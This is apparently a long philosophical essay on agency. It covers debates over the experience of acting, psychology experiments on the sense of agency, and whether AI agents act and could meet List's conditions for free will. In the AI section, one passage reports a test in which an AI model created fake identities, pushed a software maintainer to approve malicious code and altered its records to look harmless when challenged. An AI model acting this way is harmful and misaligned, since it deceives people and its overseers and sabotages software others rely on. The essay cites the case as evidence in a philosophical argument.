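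Nida-Rümelin's premise is about determination, a simpler idea than irreducible agent causation. People might well have the impression that nothing has settled what they will do, but that impression helps her only against determinism. She infers from her premise that being moved by reasons must be different from event causation. That inference works only if causes always determine their effects, and Clarke points out that the standard theory does not assume this.

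Horgan argues that agentive experience can be accurate even if determinism is true. He starts from the claim that introspection cannot settle the question. When he attends to his own experience of acting, he cannot tell whether it is compatible with determinism, and he expects that other people can't either.

Horgan then has to explain why it is almost impossible to imagine experiencing a movement both as one's own action and as the effect of one's mental states, which seems to favour Nida-Rümelin. When a sudden pain makes a man wince, for example, he experiences the wince as an effect of the pain, but not as something he does. Horgan's explanation is that people experience an effect as something that was bound to happen, and an action as something they could have held back from, so they cannot experience a movement in both ways at once. This does not show that actions lack mental causes.

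Clarke doubts that people experience effects as inevitable. A basketball player can experience her throw as causing the ball to go in without experiencing it as making this certain. He suggests that the conflict is between two perspectives, since a person experiences her own action as its agent but usually experiences a causal process as a spectator. The conflict does not always arise. A gardener straining to cut a thick branch can experience the branch coming apart as caused both by her exertions and by her. Someone watching an orchestra can see the players raise their instruments as an action, and also see that the conductor's raised baton caused it. Clarke concedes that it is hard to experience one's own exertions both as actions and as caused, and he is not sure what to make of this.

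Horgan's main argument for his own view is evolutionary. A bear needs to distinguish what it can affect by moving, such as how many berries it eats, from what it can only respond to, such as a boulder rolling toward it. Agentive experience marks this distinction vividly. The experience would be no more useful to the bear if its accuracy also required the bear to be an uncaused cause, so Horgan concludes that its accuracy very probably doesn't require this.

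This argument is weaker than Clarke's, because a useful experience can still be inaccurate. Secondary qualities, which Horgan himself discusses in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?* (Horgan and Timmons 2022), may provide an example. The paper describes a secondary quality as one that experiences present although nothing ever has it, while everyday judgments that seem to attribute it are often true. Colour is the usual example. If colour vision is useful even though nothing has the colours it presents, then the usefulness of agentive experience does not show that its accuracy requires only what the bear needs.

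Horgan also argues that people are drawn to Nida-Rümelin's side because they easily confuse not experiencing an action as caused with experiencing it as uncaused. He adds that merely asking whether determinism threatens agency leads people to use words like "free" in an unusually strict sense, and then to suppose that their experience has this strict content too. The charge of confusion is persuasive even without his theory about words.

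### The disappearing agent as a problem about experience

Supporters of the disappearing agent argument have often relied on the intuition that events in a person could never amount to her doing something. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, asks whether experience could give this intuition better support. People believe that they actively engage in their actions partly because it feels that way. If the feeling has a content that no series of events could match, the standard theory leaves the agent out.

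Hu thinks that Clarke and Horgan have not fully answered this challenge, because of a case that Nida-Rümelin put to Horgan in a dialogue published in 2020. Alexa was once a normal agent, but since a strange transformation, whenever she gets herself a cup of coffee, she feels her wish for coffee and her belief about how to get it causing her body to move. She finds this shocking. Nida-Rümelin argues that the change reveals what Alexa's earlier experience was like. If a thing that looked round now looks square, it seems to have changed because seeing it as round includes seeing it as not square. In the same way, if Alexa's actions now seem to come about differently, she must previously have experienced them as *not* caused by her wishes and beliefs.

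Hu replies that the case assumes what it is supposed to show, since it stipulates that people could experience event causation as such. When a ball breaks a window, a witness can say that the ball broke it or that the ball's rapid flight broke it, and what she saw fits both descriptions equally well. If people cannot see the difference between causation by things and causation by events, Hu sees no reason to think they can feel it in their own actions.

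Hu also considers real experiences that resemble Alexa's. Someone who flinches in pain feels a mental state moving her body, which is quite unlike reaching for a cup. But pain and fear are vivid, while the desires and beliefs behind most actions have hardly any feeling. Reaching also comes with a feeling of control, which probably reflects how smoothly the brain is selecting and guiding the movement. These two facts would explain the difference without supposing that flinching and reaching involve experiences of different kinds of causation.

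This seems right, and it suggests a further doubt about Alexa. Losing her feeling of control would be enough to make her actions seem changed. But if she still has that feeling and has merely become aware of her wishes at work, it is not obvious that her actions would seem any different to her. She might be like someone whose improved hearing lets her pick out the violas in an orchestra. The orchestra does not seem to her to have changed, and her earlier experience did not present it as having no violas.

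The experience of choosing may seem a better basis for the argument. Velleman, Bratman and Christine Korsgaard all describe a deliberating person as standing back from her desires and deciding which to act on. If she can stand back from her mental states, it might seem that she must be more than them.

Hu doubts that choosing feels like calmly inspecting one's desires from outside. Someone torn between a doctorate in philosophy and a law degree imagines herself absorbed in philosophical discussion and leans one way, then remembers the job market and leans the other. Hu also asks how a person who stood apart from *all* her attitudes could choose anything, except at random. A dieter can step back from his desire for a chocolate bar, but he does so because he believes that the bar has more calories than he needs. Being able to step back from any one of his attitudes does not show that he can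 step back from all of them at once.

### Whether experience can define activity

Nida-Rümelin says that people understand what it is to be active mainly by experiencing themselves and others as active. She therefore defines being active as whatever makes those experiences accurate. If the experiences are all illusions, nothing is ever active on her definition.

Another way to define something people know through experience is as whatever normally causes the experience, even if the experience is partly inaccurate. For example, people see the sun sink toward a still horizon, when in fact the earth is rotating. Nobody concludes from this that there are no sunsets. The word "sunset" refers to what actually happens in the evening, which astronomers discovered is an effect of the earth's rotation.

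If people understand activity in this second way, the argument fails even if they experience their actions as undetermined. Being active would be whatever normally underlies the experience of being active. This might be an intention guiding a movement, or the executive system coordinating several abilities in pursuit of a goal. Scientists could find out which it is, and they could also find that earlier events determined it.

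Nida-Rümelin calls her definition of "active" a stipulation, and she is free to use the word that way. But even if nothing were active in her sense, the vote and the spasm would still differ, and the philosophy of action began with that difference. People would still need a word for it, and "active" is the word they already use. She could answer that the vote would then be only a more complicated happening, but supporters of the reductive view deny this, so she would need a separate argument for it.

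She defines being active as meeting the conditions that make the experience veridical. If the experience is as neutral as Clarke thinks, a supporter of the reductive view could accept this definition, because events and states in the agent might be enough to meet those conditions. Her conclusion therefore depends mostly on her description of what people experience.

### The price of an illusion

But if Nida-Rümelin is right about both the experience and what "active" means, anyone who thinks that the body works deterministically must accept what she calls the illusion theory. This theory says that mechanisms in the brain create a false impression of being active, which people project onto each other and onto animals such as squirrels.

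Nida-Rümelin asks us to imagine someone whom a bad drug causes to see a friend's smile as a mechanical change in the face. If the illusion theory is true, this person sees the smile correctly and everyone else is mistaken. Most people would call the condition pathological and pity anyone who had it. Nida-Rümelin admits that this does not make the theory false, but she thinks it is a serious drawback that only compelling scientific reasons could justify accepting.

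Hu quotes a more relaxed view from an unpublished paper by Beebee, who writes about the experience of freedom. Beebee points out that we are used to things not being as they appear. For example, sticks look bent in water, and tables seem solid though they are mostly empty space. Hu answers that perception is generally reliable despite such errors, whereas an illusion of agency would occur every time anyone did anything. This distinguishes the illusion of agency from the bent stick but not from the table, since every solid object people have ever touched has seemed to fill its space completely.

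The drug case also makes the illusion seem larger than it need be. The drugged person's situation is surely sad because he no longer sees his friend as amused, but the illusion theory does not imply that she isn't amused. If the body is deterministic, then on Nida-Rümelin's own description of the experience, the mistake is only about *how* the smile comes about. The friend may still have smiled at a joke without being forced to. The case would then be much like colour on Horgan and Timmons's account of secondary qualities, where experiences are inaccurate but judgments are largely true.

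A more basic problem is that these experiences may not be evidence about determination at all. An experience supports a claim only if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. A squirrel's movements would look the same whether or not earlier events had determined them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Almost all viewers described the shapes as living beings that chased and fought each other, though the film fixed every movement in advance. Nothing in how an animal looks shows that its movements are undetermined, unlike those of the triangles. This would be a difficulty for Nida-Rümelin if she replied that such cases are exceptions and that ordinary experiences of animals are reliable.

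Nobody has proposed a way for a person to detect whether earlier events determined her movement, even though people might seem to have better access to their own actions. She does not experience most of what happens in her brain before she moves, so her not experiencing any determining events is little evidence that there were none. Experimenters can test whether agentive experience is reliable about simpler matters, such as whether a person caused an effect that she sees, but passing those tests would not show that it is reliable about determinism.

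Nida-Rümelin replies to scientific critics that philosophers should leave it to brain researchers to find out how a conscious subject might affect the brain. She can reasonably leave the detailed model to them, but her argument already has consequences for physics. If it is sound, then whenever a bird actively turns its head, its movement is not microphysically determined, and people can know this from their experience of seeing birds and moving their own heads. Beckermann, partly in response to her, complained that there is no empirical evidence for agent causation. She had already stopped claiming that people experience themselves as causes, but her view still requires physical events that earlier events do not determine, and the look of a bird turning its head is poor evidence that such events occur.

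## Experiments on the sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the "sense of agency". Their experiments investigate what produces this feeling and when it is wrong, not whether an agent is more than its states. The findings matter to anyone who treats the feeling as evidence.

### The comparator model

The most influential explanation comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe a system that works roughly as follows when a woman picks up a cup:

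1. Her goal sets a desired state, with her hand around the cup.
2. A controller in her brain computes a motor command that should produce this state.
3. The command goes to her muscles, and a copy goes to a predictor, which computes where her hand will be and what she will feel.
4. Her brain compares the predicted state with the desired one and can correct the command before her hand has moved.
5. Once her hand moves, her brain compares the predicted sensations with the actual ones.

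If the sensations match the prediction at the last step, the brain treats them as effects of her own movement and weakens them. On the comparator model, this match also gives her the sense of agency. Sensations that do not match seem to her to come from outside. Something similar may happen in language models, which seem to check a reply against what they were about to write.

In one experiment, people used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second robotic arm stroke their right palm with foam. The experimenters delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the stroke tickled, though nobody noticed any delay. So the comparison between predicted and actual touch can change what people feel even when they don't notice a mismatch.

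Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which an outside force seems to make their movements. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Such patients usually do what they meant to do. Blakemore and her colleagues suggest that the predictor is faulty, so the patient knows his goal and that his hand moved, but is not aware of starting the movement. They add that his reasoning must be faulty too, since a strange feeling alone would not convince most people that aliens were moving their hands.

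Two findings support this explanation. Patients with these delusions correct their errors normally when they can see their hand, but are slow to correct them when they would have to rely on prediction. They also feel their own touch as strongly as someone else's, whereas other people feel their own touch less strongly.

A patient with an anarchic hand has the opposite problem. One woman's right hand picked up a pencil and began scribbling, and she said that it would not do what she wanted. Blakemore and her colleagues think that the sight of an object triggers the movement and that the patient's intentions fail to suppress it. The patient still knows what she intended and where her hand is, so she notices the conflict. In *Alien limb syndrome* (2020), Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe propose instead that the brain treats its predictions about the actions an object prompts as far too precise. On either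 account, the hand's movements can be quite skilful.

| Case | Does the movement fit a prior intention? | Does it feel like the person's own doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | Yes | Yes |
| Delusion of control | Usually | No |
| Anarchic hand | No | No |
| Utilisation behaviour | No | Yes |

The entry for utilisation behaviour follows Blakemore and her colleagues. They think that patients such as Lhermitte's form no intention before they put on the second pair of spectacles, but believe afterwards that they intended to. Delusions of control show that acting does not require the feeling of acting. On the standard causal theory, the man who means to pick up a pen and does so has acted, and most people would agree, even if he says he does not control his fingers.

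### Prediction or success

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, argue that people feel in control when the result matches their goal, and that the predictor is unnecessary. The two theories usually agree, because people who predict a result have usually aimed at it.

To test the comparator model against the goal theory, the experimenters asked 16 people in each of two experiments to hit a target on a screen with one quick movement of a pen. A cover hid their arms, and the cursor was invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the experimenters sometimes gave false feedback on hits and near misses. If the comparator model is right, someone who has just missed should feel less agency when the target turns green, because the motor command predicted a miss. Participants instead rated their agency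 higher whenever they saw green, whether or not they had hit the target. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal theory by a factor of more than 10^116.

That factor compares only two simple models, and the rating question offers a more mundane explanation of the result. Participants rated their responsibility for the target's colour on a scale from "no control" to "full control". Someone who aims for green and gets red has a good reason to report little control, even if she is certain that she moved the pen. The goal theory also doesn't easily explain delusions of control, in which patients achieve their goals but still feel that someone else is acting. The experiment shows that success strongly affects what people report, but it doesn't rule out a role for prediction.

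### The I Spy study

Wegner and Wheatley proposed in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people feel they have willed an action when they infer that one of their thoughts caused it. According to their theory, people infer this only when the thought comes shortly before the action and fits it, and the action has no other obvious cause.

They tested the first condition on 51 students. Each student sat opposite a person who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. Both put their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor together over a picture of about fifty toys. About every thirty seconds, music played as a signal to stop. The student also heard words, such as "swan", through headphones.

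On four trials, the experimenters' helper forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the student heard 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. The students rated each stop from 0, "I allowed the stop to happen", to 100, "I intended to make the stop".

Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52 and the stops the helper left to them 56. They rated forced stops higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when it came earlier or after the stop. The words did not seem to affect the students' own movements. When free to stop anywhere, they stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from a named object, compared with 7.8 when the word named nothing in the picture.

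The evidence is thin for such a famous study. The helper often failed to force the stop, so there were only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had them for all four timings. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much (F = 5.00, p < .05). Later researchers have mostly tested Wegner's theory with different tasks.

It is also unclear how wrong the students were. They had their hands on the board, they had agreed to stop at about that moment, and many were looking for the object they had heard named. A student in this position may well have intended to stop on the swan, and a rating near the middle of the scale is a reasonable way to describe a joint action. The students overestimated their part in the stop, but few can have been certain that they made it alone.

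In a 2004 experiment by Wegner and others, people watched someone else's arms move where their own would normally be. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* cites it as an example of illusory agency over another person's movements. When participants heard each instruction before the arms carried it out, their average rating of control rose from about 2 to about 3 on a seven-point scale. The effect is real, but most participants still didn't feel much control.

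The feeling can also be missing when it should be present. Wegner and Valerie Fuller asked students to answer simple questions by sensing tiny movements in another person's fingers, which rested on their own. The other person heard none of the questions, yet the students answered 87 per cent correctly and credited that person with 37 per cent of the influence on their answers.

### Intentional binding

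When experimenters ask people whether they were in control, people may guess what the experimenter wants to hear. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues described an effect that seemed to avoid this problem. Participants watched a clock hand and pressed a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. The experimenters compared these reports with reports from trials in which the key press or the tone occurred alone.

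When people pressed the key voluntarily, they judged the press to be about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when each occurred alone. The interval between them therefore seemed about 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the interval seemed about 58 milliseconds longer. Haggard's group called the shortening intentional binding, and many researchers adopted it as a measure of the sense of agency.

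Intentional binding is now a doubtful measure of agency. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people also bind a tone to a key press they watch a machine make, though less strongly than to their own. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and his colleagues showed people a hand pressing a button in virtual reality, and binding was about as strong when people only watched as when they pressed the button themselves. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) cites such results as evidence that physical causation can produce the effect without any intention. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, adds that binding often does not correlate with what people say about their control.

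Binding does vary with some things that matter to agency. In 2016, Emilie Caspar and her colleagues found that people who gave another person a mild electric shock showed less binding when an experimenter ordered the shock than when they chose to give it. But if binding mostly reflects a belief that one event caused another, the orders may have changed how people understood the causes rather than how much control they felt.

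### Libet's clock and Schurger's noise

In 1983 the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Participants watched a spot that circled a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and reported where it was when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movements.

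In movements that people had not planned in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but people reported first feeling the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, although he thought a person could still veto it. Wegner and Wheatley concluded instead that unconscious events may cause both the intention and the movement, in which case the intention itself causes nothing.

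The order of events has held up fairly well. A 2021 meta-analysis by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese found a similar pattern, though few studies had measured both the potential and the reported intention well enough to compare them. The reported times are less reliable. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep just after people pressed a button and found that people reported a later decision when the beep came later. So people partly reconstruct the time of their decision from what happens afterwards.

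The most important challenge concerns what the potential is. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene modelled the decision about when to move with a fluctuating quantity x, which changes over each short time step Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, constant push toward moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back more strongly as x grows. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, just below the threshold for movement. Random fluctuations eventually carry it over the threshold, and the person moves.

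Researchers find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings of brain activity at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. If Schurger is right, this method selects stretches of noise that happened to end by crossing the threshold for movement, so the average must rise beforehand even though nothing was decided when the rise began. Averaging river levels before a hundred floods would also show a steady rise, even though a flood was not yet certain when the water began to rise.

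To test the model, the experimenters interrupted people with a click while they were waiting to move and told them to respond as fast as possible. If x fluctuates all the time, people should respond fastest when x happens to be near the threshold. The voltage before the click was indeed more negative on the trials with the fastest responses.

If the model is correct, Libet did not find an unconscious decision half a second before the movement. The moment of commitment may be much closer to the time people report, but the model does not show that awareness comes first or that it causes anything. It also does not explain every early signal. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and his colleagues used brain scans to predict, several seconds before people reported deciding, which of two buttons they would press. The predictions were about 60 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50, which suggests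 a bias more than a completed decision.

All these tasks also involve choices that do not matter. In a 2019 study, Uri Maoz and his colleagues asked people to choose which of two charities would receive a real donation. The readiness potential was absent or much weaker than when the choice did not affect how much each charity received. Even a complete account of Libet's wrist movements might therefore explain little about how someone decides whom to vote for.

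### Asking ordinary people

Philosophers who say that people experience their choices as undetermined usually rely on their own experience. In a 2004 study, Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner tested the claim by asking American students to imagine having made a difficult choice and thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise." About 62 per cent said this meant they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. About 35 per cent said it meant they could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same.

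Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols found the opposite in 2013. They explained determinism to their participants and asked whether the feeling of being able to choose either option was consistent with it. Participants tended to say that it was not, whether the choice was real or imagined, present or past, morally important or not. They did think that not knowing what one will do was consistent with determinism, so they do not seem to have confused being able to choose with being unable to predict their choice.

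The results probably differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Nahmias and his colleagues asked what people mean by a sentence about the past, which people may understand in an everyday sense. Deery and his colleagues asked people to judge a question about determinism, which people often misunderstand. In 2010 Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that most people who thought determinism ruled out free will also thought it meant that a person's decisions have no effect on what she does. Determinism does not imply this, and anyone who thinks it does will naturally find determinism inconsistent with the experience of choosing.

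Deery and his colleagues therefore give some support to Nida-Rümelin's description of the experience, and show that not only philosophers describe it this way. But both studies collected people's opinions about their experience. If Horgan is right that introspection cannot reveal whether the experience is compatible with determinism, those opinions will reflect whatever theory the question suggests. Neither study asked whether people experience themselves as causes in addition to their mental states, the description Clarke disputes.

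### Agency over decisions

Kong points out that psychologists have studied some kinds of agency far more than others, and proposes separating three:

- agency over outcomes, such as making a light come on;
- agency over movements, such as moving one's hand smoothly;
- agency over decisions, which is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it, even if no movement follows.

Someone who decides not to send an angry letter experiences deciding but makes no movement, and the standard tasks cannot measure that experience. Kong is concerned that generative AI can influence people while they are still making up their minds, leaving them in control of their movements but not their decisions. According to Kong, agency over decisions arises when a person's uncertainty about what to do gives way to a stable commitment.

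There is little direct evidence for this yet. Kong cites a 2021 experiment by Edmundo Lopez-Sola and colleagues, in which people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. This shows that the feeling does not require movement, but the experiment still measured agency over an outcome rather than a decision. A study of agency over decisions would have to vary who or what shaped the decision while keeping the movement and its effects the same.

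The distinction between deciding and causing an outcome is useful even without new data. Horgan and Nida-Rümelin's discussions of the freedom to do otherwise are largely about the experience of deciding, whereas I Spy and most binding experiments concern outcomes. A person who is wrong about whether she stopped a cursor could still be right that she decided to stop it.

### The debunking argument

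Wegner concluded from experiments like these that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. He and Wheatley compare it to a magic trick, in which the audience sees an apparent cause but not the real one. In its simplest form, the argument is that a mechanism in the brain produces the feeling of agency and can do so even when the person did not cause the event, so the feeling is usually false.

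This does not follow. A mechanism in the brain also produces visual experience, and it can go wrong, but most of what people see is there. The argument needs the premise that the mechanism behind the experience of will often goes wrong in ordinary life. Wegner seems to accept this premise, since he writes in *The mind's best trick* that experiences of will "frequently depart" from the actual causes.

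Laboratory errors cannot establish that premise, because how often the feeling of agency is right depends on how often movements are forced. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people feel agency over 95 per cent of the movements they make and 50 per cent of the movements that someone else secretly forces. If one movement in a hundred is forced, then out of 10,000 movements they will feel agency over 9,405 of their own and 50 of the forced ones, so the feeling will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If half of all movements were forced, it would be right only about 66 per cent of the time. I Spy gives some idea of how often people feel agency over forced movements, but not of how often movements are forced outside the laboratory, which is surely rare.

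Both theories also give reasons to expect the mechanism to be reliable. The comparator uses a copy of the command that moves the hand. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* notes that the comparator's main purpose is to control movement, and it could hardly do that if its predictions were usually wrong. Wegner's three conditions are also quite good evidence of causation, since a thought that comes just before an action, fits it and has no obvious rival often causes it. Wegner and Wheatley concede that the real and apparent causes probably sometimes correspond.

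Wegner has a stronger argument, however, because he could accept that people are usually right about which movements are theirs and still deny that their conscious intentions cause those movements. If unconscious events produce both the intention and the movement, the feeling that the intention caused the movement would always be false, even if it reliably distinguished a person's own movements from other people's. This would also count against the standard causal theory, unless the intentions in that theory can be unconscious.

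The evidence for Wegner's claim is weak. Part of it comes from Libet's results, which are no longer clear evidence of an unconscious decision, and part comes from actions that people perform without knowing it. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* describes facilitators who held the hands of people unable to speak and unknowingly typed the messages themselves. These cases show that people sometimes act without consciously intending to, but Wegner would need to show that all actions come about in this way.

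Alfred Mele has stressed evidence on the other side. In a 2002 study by Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran, 35 per cent of students who read about the health benefits of exercise went on to exercise in the following week. Among students who read the same material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, 91 per cent did. Forming a specific intention seems to have made a large difference to what they did. Wegner could answer that the brain events underlying the intention caused the exercise, but that answer would rely on the exclusion principle that List and Menzies dispute, not on the experiments.

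A narrower debunking argument applies to the non-reductive view. Suppose the experience of acting does present the agent as contributing more than her mental states do. If a comparison of signals would produce that experience whether or not she made such a contribution, then having the experience is no evidence that she did. The argument requires a complete explanation of the feeling that does not appeal to an irreducible agent, but it does not require the feeling to be wrong often.

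Psychologists can explain a good deal about why a touch feels self-produced, or why someone feels that she moved a cursor, without mentioning an irreducible agent. But their explanation is incomplete. Di Paolo and Buhrmann (2017), in *The sense of agency*, object that theories based on comparing signals do not explain how these computations become a person's experience. Psychologists have also hardly begun to measure the experience of deciding, so someone who bases the non-reductive view on that experience can still say that nobody has explained it.

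## Whether AI systems act

Hardly anyone doubts that people and other animals act, whatever their acting consists in, but with AI systems this has to be established first. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and observe that AI developers increasingly rely on it. AI systems plainly have this capacity in a loose sense, since they book appointments and edit files, but in that sense acid also acts upon metal. The dispute is about whether booking an appointment is something an AI system does, as voting is something the woman at the meeting does, or only something that happens in it.

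### How an AI agent works

At the centre of most AI agents is a language model, a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The network computes a score z for each token, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. Suppose the only candidates are "Friday", "Thursday" and "Monday", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. "Friday" then has a probability of 67 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 87 per cent at 0.5. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network.

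*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes several other ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and other methods keep only the few most probable tokens and draw one of them at random. The random numbers usually come from an ordinary calculation that starts from a number called a seed, so in principle the same text and seed give the same output.

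A language model by itself only produces text. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, lists what other software must add to make an agent: a memory, a loop that keeps querying the model, descriptions of the surroundings, a way to turn outputs into actions and often a list of goals that goes into every query. Suppose that a woman asks an AI agent to move her dental appointment to a morning next week when she is free. The task might go like this:

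1. The software puts her request into a text, together with descriptions of two tools, her calendar and the dentist's booking site.
2. The model's output continues the text with a line in a fixed format that requests the calendar. The software recognises the format, looks up the calendar and adds the result. She is free on Thursday and Friday mornings.
3. The next output requests the dentist's free times, and the software adds those too. Thursday morning is full, but Friday at ten is open.
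4. The next output contains the sentence "Friday at ten fits" and a request to book that time. The software sends the request and the site confirms it.
5. The last output is a message to the woman, and the loop stops.

A network trained only to predict text would not do this reliably. Given the woman's request, it might continue her email instead. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of human writing. An algorithm compares the network's prediction of each token with the actual token and adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs.

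Further training, called post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good replies. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the network generates replies, people or programs score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The developers of InstructGPT, an early example, made it from the language model GPT-3 by rewarding replies that people judged good. Developers now also reward success at whole tasks that involve tools. The parameters normally stay fixed once the system is in use, so during the woman's task only the text changes.

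### Where an action would be

No single token seems to be an action. When an AI system books an appointment for a patient, sampling the token "Friday" is more like the firing of a nerve. The booking is a better candidate, and as in Davidson's example of the light switch, one event could have several descriptions. Sending the request might also be booking the appointment and taking the last free hour from another patient.

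On the standard causal theory, this booking is an action if states that function as desire, belief and intention cause it in the right way. The woman's request and the calendar entries in the text might help to serve these functions, and so might patterns of activity in the network. The sentence "Friday at ten fits" looks like an intention, but it functions as one only if a different sentence in its place would have led to a different booking. This test is needed because a sentence in the output may merely accompany the real cause.

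Causal deviance is possible here too. Suppose a stray symbol in the sentence crashes the booking software, which books the first free time after a crash, and that time happens to be Friday at ten. The supposed intention has then caused the booking it was about, but the system has not booked the appointment intentionally.

### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, written for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, sets out when an AI system would not only act but act freely. He thinks that free will requires three things:

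- intentional agency, which is acting toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities, which are different courses of action the system could take;
- causal control, which means that the system's intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour requires them. He takes the idea from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict in terms of beliefs and desires is by definition an intentional system. List, however, treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to drive.

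Critics of applying the first condition to AI point out that a language model may give different people inconsistent answers, so its outputs do not seem to express stable beliefs. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that accurate internal representations of the world could help a network predict text, so training might produce beliefs as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models have internal representations of space and time that stay much the same when a prompt is reworded. Whether a given system has beliefs is then largely an empirical question.

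It can be hard to describe what AI agents do without mentioning goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute observed Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Explaining these steps in terms of a goal shows how they are connected in a way that listing billions of multiplications does not.

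An AI agent's outputs might fit an explanation in terms of goals only because it has learned to imitate people who had goals. A film of a burglar also makes sense in terms of the burglar's plans, though the film itself has no plans. But the film would continue in the same way if someone locked the window, while the AI agent would probably have looked for another morning if Friday at ten had been full. Imitation that adjusts to new obstacles to reach the same result is at least much closer to having a goal.

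Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that AI agents are this steady. They argue that agents built on language models inherit the models' faults, including false statements and vulnerability to prompts that override their safeguards, so people should not presume that these agents keep coherent goals or act with intention. This is a good reason to test each system. If small changes in wording made the agent abandon the appointment for something unrelated, a goal would not explain its behavior. But occasional failures would not show that the agent doesn't act, because people who forget their goals or are easily talked out of their plans still act.

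### Possibility in a deterministic program

List's second condition seems to exclude any system that runs on deterministic code. He answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose Friday at ten and Friday at eleven are both open and the woman has no preference. The AI agent books ten o'clock with one random seed and eleven with another. A complete description of the computer includes the seed and so allows only one outcome, while a description of the agent's goals and beliefs omits the seed and allows both. In List's sense, an option is possible for the agent if the agent's state at this higher level is compatible with taking it.

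This does not require randomness. With greedy decoding, the text determines the output, but many differently worded texts could give the agent the same goals and beliefs, and some might lead to a different booking. List argues that free will requires neither indeterministic code nor unpredictability. His friends know he prefers non-alcoholic drinks, so they can predict that he will order one at a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

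Even a roulette wheel has this kind of possibility. If someone describes the wheel only as spinning, every number is possible, even if its exact speed has already fixed where the ball will land. List can say that the wheel has no beliefs or goals, so it has no options to choose from. That is a fair answer, but it relies on intentional agency, rather than this kind of possibility, to distinguish the AI system from the wheel. An incompatibilist will also object that the seed had already settled which hour the agent would book. List would say much the same about the microscopic state of a person's brain, so the disagreement is about determinism in general and not about machines.

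List's third condition, causal control, is the difference-making test that he and Menzies applied to the monkey's intention. An AI system meets it if changes in its goals and representations go with changes in what it does, while the details of the computation are too specific to make the difference. One could test the AI agent by changing its representation of when the woman is free, keeping everything else the same as far as possible, and seeing whether the booking changes to match.

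A chess program seems to pass List's test too easily, since it evaluates the legal moves and picks the best one. List denies that such a program has free will, because treating it as a chooser must explain it clearly better than treating it as a device that maps each position to the next, and it doesn't. He adds that an AI system could meet this requirement if it were so complex that explaining it without goals was not practically feasible. But feasibility depends on who is explaining, and language models would not lose an ability if researchers learned to explain them without mentioning goals. The test works better as List officially presents it, as evidence for internal states that researchers can then look for directly.

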